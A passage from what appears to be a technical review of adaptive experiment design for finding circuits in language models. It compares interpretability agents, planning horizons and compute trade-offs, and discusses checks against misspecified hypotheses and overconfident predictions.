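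Haklay and colleagues tested how much the experiments mattered by mixing the experimental results with shuffled copies. Both systems got much worse once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, so they did not rely on memory alone. Below that share, their accuracy hardly changed, possibly because they relied on memory or could still detect the original pattern.

The published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. An earlier analysis of Pythia-160M labelled head 6 in layer 2 a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the preceding word. In 150 passages of ordinary text, that word received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this and described the head differently would lose marks.

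Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model's output. The researcher measures the effect of swapping every pair of heads in a circuit, then checks whether swapping heads within a group changes the output less than swapping heads in different groups. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the published groups scored 0.21, while the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and the one-shot system's −0.08. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, the one-shot system scored higher than the agent, at −0.09 compared with −0.13.

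The swap test can check whether heads belong together, but not whether the description of their shared job is right. It applies to pairs of existing heads, so it would need some adaptation to work on features.

Agents that explain single features face related problems. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which proposes a label for a feature and tests it on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not. It then revises the label to improve the weakest scores. InterpAgent first labelled one feature as being about understanding technology and troubleshooting, but every revised label correctly identified it as responding to informal French.

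Across a larger set of features, a revised label beat the original 64% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, each comparison included up to four revised labels and only one original. With four revised labels, all as good as the original, one of them would win 80% of the time by chance. The agent had also improved the labels using the same seven measures that the final ranking used to judge them. These win rates are therefore weak evidence that repeated testing helps, although individual cases are convincing.

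Most of InterpAgent's experiments change the text, not the network's activations, so they are not interventions in the sense used here. InterpAgent can also amplify or suppress a feature, but by default this does not affect the ranking.

*automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 38% of 50 explanations from Delphi, a standard tool for labelling features, failed in recognisable ways. To fix these failures, the researchers built an agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model, but it only matched Delphi's scores.

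### Written plans and computed plans

Before each test, HyVE writes a plan that lists the prediction, the steps, the activations to change and the result that would refute the hypothesis. This plan gives instructions for only one test, unlike the computed plans in the earlier sections, which rank possible first interventions by expected gain over the planning horizon. That ranking requires probabilities for the hypotheses and the outcomes, and HyVE's plan does not include them.

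A written plan can have several steps and still be short-sighted. In the four-feature case, an agent might plan to ablate feature 1 first because it is the most likely candidate, then ablate features 1 and 2 together if the score doesn't drop. This plan is reasonable, but choosing one intervention at a time would lead to the same sequence. An agent might happen to suggest the better order, but it could not show that the order was better without calculating the expected gains.

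Written plans can also include tests that can't distinguish between competing hypotheses. Suppose an agent hypothesizes that a head copies the previous word and predicts that ablating the head will lower the score. If the score drops, the agent counts this as support and moves on. But every other account in which the head matters predicts the same drop, so the test is expected to provide no information about which account is right. HyVE is vulnerable to this because it tests one hypothesis at a time and stops when the evidence supports it. Haklay and colleagues' agent at least lists several rival hypotheses before it chooses.

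The two kinds of plan could work together. A language model could propose the hypotheses and interventions and estimate the probability of each result under each hypothesis, while an ordinary program calculates the expected gains. The estimates would first need checking against real runs, because poor predictions did so much harm in Guo's simulations.

### Looking for failures without distorting the score

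Researchers can also choose interventions adaptively to estimate how often an existing explanation fails. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, first requires the researcher to state which inputs and interventions the explanation is meant to cover. An explanation may predict the effects of small changes well but fail when half the components change at once, so a score means little without that statement.

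Concentrating tests on likely failures finds them sooner but distorts the estimated failure rate. Suppose an explanation covers 100 equally important interventions and fails on five. If a researcher suspects those five and draws half the tests from them and half from the whole list, about 52% of the tests will fail, although the true failure rate is 5%.

Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the result of each intervention $a$ by $\Pi(a)/q(a)$, where $\Pi(a)$ is the probability of $a$ under the original claim and $q(a)$ is its probability under the focused search. In the example, each failing intervention has a weight of $0.01/0.105$, or about 0.095, and the others have a weight of 2. The weighted failure rate is 5% on average, as it should be. The search probabilities may depend on earlier results, provided the researcher fixes them before seeing the next result.

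Focused search can still take many runs to estimate the failure rate precisely. Drawing half the tests from a suspect list can double the largest weight, which doubles the width of the simplest confidence interval. Restoring the original width takes roughly four times as many runs. Asiaee therefore also uses intervals that narrow when the results vary little. In tests on image networks and the Mary-and-John circuit, these intervals cut the number of runs needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

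Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, these also remain valid if the researcher looks at the results after every run and stops when they seem clear enough. This matters for agents that decide for themselves when to stop. But the method only tests an existing explanation. It does not calculate which intervention would best separate several explanations, and it doesn't plan a sequence of interventions.

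### The missing comparison

None of these systems provides a clean test of one-step choice against planning:

| System | What it optimises | How it chooses the next step | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MechRL*, first version | Damage from single ablations | Trained policy, with up to five immediate candidates scored | Random choice without the extra candidates |
| *MechRL*, revised | A small, faithful circuit | Policy trained on whole pruning episodes | A separate search for each behaviour |
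| Self-interventional learning | Predictions of ablations not run | Order fixed before any pair result | Random order |
| HyVE | A supported description | One hypothesis and test at a time | Four language models |
| Haklay and colleagues' agent | A description of each component | One round of experiments at a time | A fixed set of experiments |
| InterpAgent | Seven scores for a label | One round of revisions at a time | The original label |

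No published system appears to use active inference to find circuits in a neural network. No experiment on a network's internal components appears to have compared a horizon of one with a longer horizon while keeping the menu of interventions, the hypotheses and the total computation the same. Some policies maximise information over a whole sequence, such as the one that Lejeune Herman and colleagues trained for factor screening, but their tests used simulated responses.

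The 84 transformers in Khan and colleagues' benchmark could be a starting point for such an experiment, because their true circuits are known. The researcher would give both methods the same joint ablations and count the computation used for planning as well as for running the network. The researcher would also have to include a full sweep and random choice as baselines. But the circuits average only about two components each, and many may be so simple that any method would find them quickly. A useful test would need larger circuits, some with backups, and a budget too small to try every intervention.

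## Deciding how far ahead to plan

Since no experiment has settled the question on real circuits, a researcher has to decide case by case whether planning is worthwhile. These steps run from the simplest option to the most demanding, and many searches can stop early:

1. Estimate the price of running the whole menu. If it is affordable, run everything.
2. If it isn't, shorten the menu with a quick estimate such as attribution patching, and check what the shortlist leaves out.
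3. Add joint interventions where redundancy is likely, then ask again whether the whole menu is affordable.
4. If it still isn't, use one-step choice.
5. Plan further ahead only if tests on simulated circuits show that the runs saved are worth more than the planning.

A full sweep needs no prior or table of predictions, so mistakes in them can't affect the results, but it must correct for the number of tests. If 144 irrelevant heads each have a 5% chance of looking important because of noise, about seven will. Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error rate by the number of components, which reduces 5% to about 0.035% per head for 144 heads.

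For the second step, the researcher can keep everything on the shortlist, patch everything else and measure how well the network still performs. Khadka did this with the shortlists of 3,000 edges in *MechRL*. Faithfulness ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 depending on the behaviour, and a search within a shortlist can hardly exceed that shortlist's score. For induction, the list needed about 16,000 edges to contain a faithful circuit, so Khadka left induction out of the revised study.

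Redundancy is likely where several components do the same job, or where ablating a group does more damage than the sum of the separate effects. A shortlist of 20 heads has 190 pairs, so ablating every head and every pair takes 210 interventions. The researcher may be able to run them all.

### The break-even rule

Let $R_1$ be the average number of runs that one-step choice needs to reach a given level of certainty, and $R_H$ the number needed with a planning horizon of $H$. If a run has price $c$, and the planning for the whole search has price $P_1$ or $P_H$, then planning ahead pays when

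$$(R_1-R_H)\,c \;>\; P_H-P_1.$$

The resources used can be measured in forward passes, hours or money, provided both sides use the same unit. $P_H$ should include replanning after each result and any simulations used to estimate $R_H$.

Huan and colleagues call for ways to estimate or bound the benefit of looking ahead that take little computation and can be used before solving the full planning problem. Entropy gives one simple bound. If the hypotheses start with $S$ bits of uncertainty and no run can provide more than $g$ bits, every policy needs at least $S/g$ runs on average to settle the question. If choosing one run at a time takes $R_1$ runs on average, planning can save at most $R_1-S/g$ runs. If doing those extra runs would take less work than planning, there is no need to build a planner.

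A large gap between the one-step average and the lower bound means only that planning might help. In the earlier example with a localising run, the question has one bit of uncertainty, so the lower bound is one run. One-step choice averages 2.75 runs, which leaves a gap of 1.75, but the better plan takes two runs and so saves only 0.75.

If the bound allows a useful saving, the researcher can estimate the saving by simulation. Each trial draws a circuit from the prior, generates results from the table of predictions, and counts how many runs each policy needs. If the difference between the policies has a standard deviation of about one run across trials, 1,000 trials give a standard error of about 0.03 runs. The simulated circuits should include backups and components that work only together. Some trials should generate noisier results than the planner assumes, because a plan that saves runs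 only when its predictions are exactly right is unlikely to save any on a real network.

### The calculation for 144 heads

Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 10,296 ablations per set of prompts. Planning two steps adaptively over single heads requires examining 82,944 branches for each hypothesis. With one hypothesis per head, that is about 12 million operations, roughly 1/400 of the computation in one forward pass on a short sentence.

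Planning two steps ahead takes almost no computation, but it saves no runs if exactly one head matters and the results are clean. When every head is equally likely to be the one that matters, ablating them one at a time takes about 72.5 runs on average, whatever the order. When attribution scores make some heads more likely than others, the best order starts with the most likely, and choosing one step at a time already follows that order.

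Planning takes far more computation when the pairs are on the menu and each pair is also a hypothesis. A two-step plan then needs about 4.6 trillion operations for each choice, the equivalent of about 910 forward passes. The table shows how many runs planning would have to save to break even over ten choices:

| Prompts in each run | Single heads only | Heads and all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 runs | 9,100 runs |
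| 100 | less than 0.001 runs | 91 runs |
| 10,000 | less than 0.001 runs | 0.9 runs |

The researcher has no reason to choose which pairs to ablate, because testing every pair would take much less time than writing down the predictions for a planner. Ablating every pair on 100 short prompts takes about a million forward passes, which a fast GPU running at $10^{14}$ operations per second could finish in about a minute. If the researcher did choose, ten planned runs would have to replace about a hundred runs chosen one at a time, at 100 prompts per run.

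Khadka's measurements allow a similar calculation for a policy trained in advance. Training the *MechRL* policy took about 600,000 forward passes, and using it takes about 2,500 per behaviour. ACDC averaged about 8,300 passes on the ten behaviours in the comparison, with a range of 3,401 to 19,940. The policy would have to find circuits for about 100 behaviours before it saved as many passes as its training used. This estimate favours the policy, because it ignores the fact that ACDC found the smaller circuit for nine of the ten behaviours. It also leaves out further training, without which at least four of the new behaviours fell short of 0.9 faithfulness. That training adds about 40,000 passes for each behaviour, more than ACDC used on any of the ten.

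### Large evaluations and human judgement

Suppose instead that a researcher has a shortlist of 144 heads in a model with 70 billion parameters and must test each ablation on 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. At the same computing speed, one run takes nearly four hours. Testing each head on its own takes 23 days, and testing every pair takes about four and a half years. Planning ten choices two steps ahead, with the pairs included, takes about half a second.

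Planning now takes almost no compute, so the decision depends on how many runs it saves. If exactly one head matters and joint ablations give clean results, one-step choice halves the list of candidate heads with each run and takes 7.22 runs on average. The entropy bound is 7.17 runs, so even a perfect plan could save only 0.05 runs, or about 12 minutes. A researcher would gain far more from making joint ablations available than from planning further ahead.

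Each run also takes longer when a person has to interpret the result. At 20 minutes per result, a sweep of 144 heads takes 48 hours of work, while repeated halving takes less than two and a half. On a processor that does ten billion operations per second, planning four steps ahead over the single heads takes about 100 seconds per choice. Ten choices take about 17 minutes to plan, so planning saves time overall if it avoids one review.

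That calculation assumes the reviewer records only whether the score dropped. Human reviewers are useful because they notice more than that, but allowing more judgements makes planning harder. With ten possible judgements instead of two, the same four-step plan takes about 17 hours per choice. The researcher would also have to predict how often a reviewer would give each judgement under each hypothesis, and those predictions may be little better than guesses.

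### Parallel runs

An adaptive policy has to wait for each result before choosing the next intervention. If several machines are free, or one GPU can process many copies of a prompt in one batch, each with a different ablation, this wait may matter more than the number of runs.

Suppose again that exactly one of the 144 heads matters and joint ablations give clean results. As in the eight-feature case, a fixed batch can give every head its own pattern of drops, here with eight joint ablations. One-step choice needs only 7.22 runs on average but has to do them one after another. If each run takes six hours, the batch finishes in six hours on eight machines, while the sequence takes about 43 hours.

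If each run has price $c$ and each wait for results has price $w$, the totals are

$$\text{batch: } 8c+w,\qquad \text{sequence: } 7.22\,(c+w).$$

The batch is better if avoiding a wait is worth more than an eighth of a run. With single-head ablations only, the batch must include 143 runs, while the sequence averages 72.5. The batch is then better if avoiding a wait is worth more than about 99% of a run.

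Noise makes feedback more useful, because the researcher can repeat a doubtful test or stop early. As a compromise, the researcher can run small batches and update the probabilities between them. Haklay and colleagues' agent worked roughly this way, with about three tool calls per round. Huan and colleagues list combining batches with sequential choices as an open problem, so there is no general formula for the best batch size. A researcher could start with batches as large as the hardware can run at once.

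### When no hypothesis is right

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that a wrong model does damage twice, because the researcher uses it both to choose the data and to interpret them. They show how the errors combine. Let $f^*(a)$ be the true effect of intervention $a$, $\bar f(a)$ the prediction of the best available model, and $\hat f(a)$ the prediction of the model that the researcher ends up with. Averaged over the interventions of interest, the squared error is

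$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f-f^*)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar f-f^*)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\bigr]+2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)\bigr].$$

The first term is the error of the best available model, which more runs cannot reduce. The second comes from limited data. The third is positive when the two errors point the same way and negative when they partly cancel. Expected information gain does not account for the first or third term. Tang and colleagues propose a score that also rewards representative data and data likely to make the errors cancel. In their experiments, this score did better than informativeness alone.

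For a circuit, the first term is large when the true explanation is missing from the list. A long plan then uses its later steps to separate explanations that are all wrong. The sign of this is that the leading hypothesis explains the chosen runs well but fails on other interventions. To check for it, the researcher can draw a random set of interventions before the search begins and keep their results out of every update. Tomaszewski similarly tested a predictor on ablations that the program had not yet run, and Khanzadeh and colleagues used random checks to expose most of their void certificates.

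The random set should come from the full menu, because the shortlist may have excluded the right component. It should also include joint interventions, since single ablations won't reveal a missing backup. If the leading hypothesis gives each predicted result a probability of 90%, it should be wrong about twice in 20 independent checks. If the hypothesis were right, seven or more errors would occur in only about one in 400 such sets of checks, so a researcher who sees that many should stop the search and look for new hypotheses.

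Random runs are useful during the search too. Tang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error. The bound grows with the largest value of $\Pi(a)/q(a)$, where $\Pi(a)$ is how often intervention $a$ occurs among those of interest and $q(a)$ is how often it occurs in the data. This ratio becomes very large if the search almost never tries some interventions. If one run in five is a random draw from $\Pi$, the ratio cannot exceed five. The bound assumes independent runs, so it is only a guide for an adaptive search.

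### Overconfident predictions

A researcher can list the right hypothesis and still trust its predictions too much. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and predict opposite results. The researcher assumes each result is 95% reliable and stops once either hypothesis reaches 95% probability, so the search ends after one result. If results are only 80% reliable, the researcher will stop with the wrong answer one time in five.

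Errors build up over a longer plan. A search that halves 144 heads has to get at least seven results right in a row. If each result is 95% reliable, it gets all seven right 70% of the time, but at 80% reliability it does so only 21% of the time. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that a wrong model can lead to choosing experiments that look highly informative but turn out not to be. Longer horizons make this more likely, because the planner compares many more continuations and tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated.

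Guo's simulations suggest that one-step choice can work well despite some kinds of error. When the noise was three times as large as assumed in planning, choosing by information gain found the right hypothesis 94% of the time, compared with 74% for random choice. But the simulations used synthetic problems with a horizon of one, so they don't show how quickly the advantage would disappear over a longer plan.

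To check the predictions, the researcher should write down a probability for each result before the run and compare these probabilities with what happens. Of the results given a probability of 90%, about nine in ten should occur. HyVE's written plans already include the expected result, so Khan and colleagues could collect this record by also asking for a probability. The comparison should include the random runs, because predictions may be accurate for the interventions the search favours and poor elsewhere.

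If the predictions are too confident, the model may be leaving out something that varies. Huan and colleagues describe adding an unknown for such effects and averaging over it. For example, if ablating the right head lowers the score 95% of the time without self-repair and 35% of the time with it, and self-repair has a probability of 25%, the averaged prediction is 80%. However, whether self-repair occurs doesn't change between runs, so repeated tests of the same head share the error. The researcher should therefore keep self-repair in the belief state and update its probability, instead of treating each unexpected result as independent noise.

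Some methods allow for errors in the model when choosing an experiment. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* looks for the experiment with the best worst-case gain when reality may differ from the model by a limited amount. Without that limit, the worst case is a result unrelated to the hypotheses, which makes every experiment worthless. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) changes the rule for updating beliefs from data, both when choosing experiments and when interpreting their results. Huan and colleagues likewise argue that a robust design makes little sense if the researcher then interprets the results using only the faulty model.

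Replanning after every result limits the damage from early mistakes, provided the researcher also revises the predictions. An exact plan for the whole budget already specifies what to do after each listed result, so recalculating it with the same model would change nothing. Replanning helps when the planning horizon is shorter than the budget, or when the latest results show that the error rates were wrong.

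### Ablations that disrupt the network

The large joint ablations that split a long list in half are also the most likely to put the network into a state it never reaches in ordinary use. Ablating 72 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small would probably lower the score whichever head mattered, so the run would provide almost no information instead of the one bit assumed in the plan.

In Asiaee's tests on an image classifier, one simplified version of the classifier matched the original less often as interventions grew stronger. This version kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. When each of those units had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, the two classifiers agreed 99% of the time. Agreement fell to 69% when the chance was 50%. An explanation tested only with small changes might therefore fail at the first step of a plan that begins with very large ones.

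Ablating a random set of heads of the same size is a good control for a joint ablation. If ablating 14 random heads rarely lowers the score but ablating 30 usually does, the researcher should cap joint ablations well below 30. A clean ablation of 14 of 144 equally likely heads gives only 0.46 bits of information, but a larger one that always broke the behaviour would give none.

The researcher can also repeat the most important runs with a different replacement for the ablated activations. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares three replacements: activations from another prompt, averages over many prompts, and zeros. The circuit's structure stays the same, but it receives different signals from the rest of the network. A conclusion that holds only with zeros may reflect the damage caused by zeroing more than the circuit itself. The study also tests each circuit on prompts that were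 not used to select it, which guards against explanations that fit only the original examples.

### Random choice at equal cost

A planner can pass all these checks and still be no better than picking interventions at random. A fair comparison gives random selection the same total computation as the planner, including the computation used for planning. With the heads and pairs of GPT-2 small, random selection would get about 910 extra forward passes for each two-step choice.

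Careful choice is likely to help most when there are many possible experiments and only a few can be run. In Guo's tests with 12 hypotheses, 24 possible experiments and four runs, choosing by information gain identified the right hypothesis 93% of the time and choosing at random 52%, even though the predictions contained moderate errors. The choice matters less when more runs are allowed. In Guo's five-hypothesis problems with errors of the same size, choosing by variance was right 61% of the time after one run, 94% after four and 97% after eight, and the informed rules gave more similar results as the number of runs grew. If runs take little time or compute, doing a few more may therefore help as much as using a better planner.

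Directed sampling can even require more samples than random sampling when the aim is to confirm an explanation that is already good. Asiaee needed 64 random samples to certify that one simplified image network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time, but 131 when the sampling concentrated on units expected to have large effects.

For the Mary-and-John task, about 100 samples were enough to certify that restoring a 13-head circuit recovered at least 90% of the behaviour on average. A circuit of three name-mover heads passed the same test after 110 samples, so the test doesn't show which circuit is the better explanation. The comparison with random choice should therefore count how often each method finds an intervention on which the two circuits' predictions differ.
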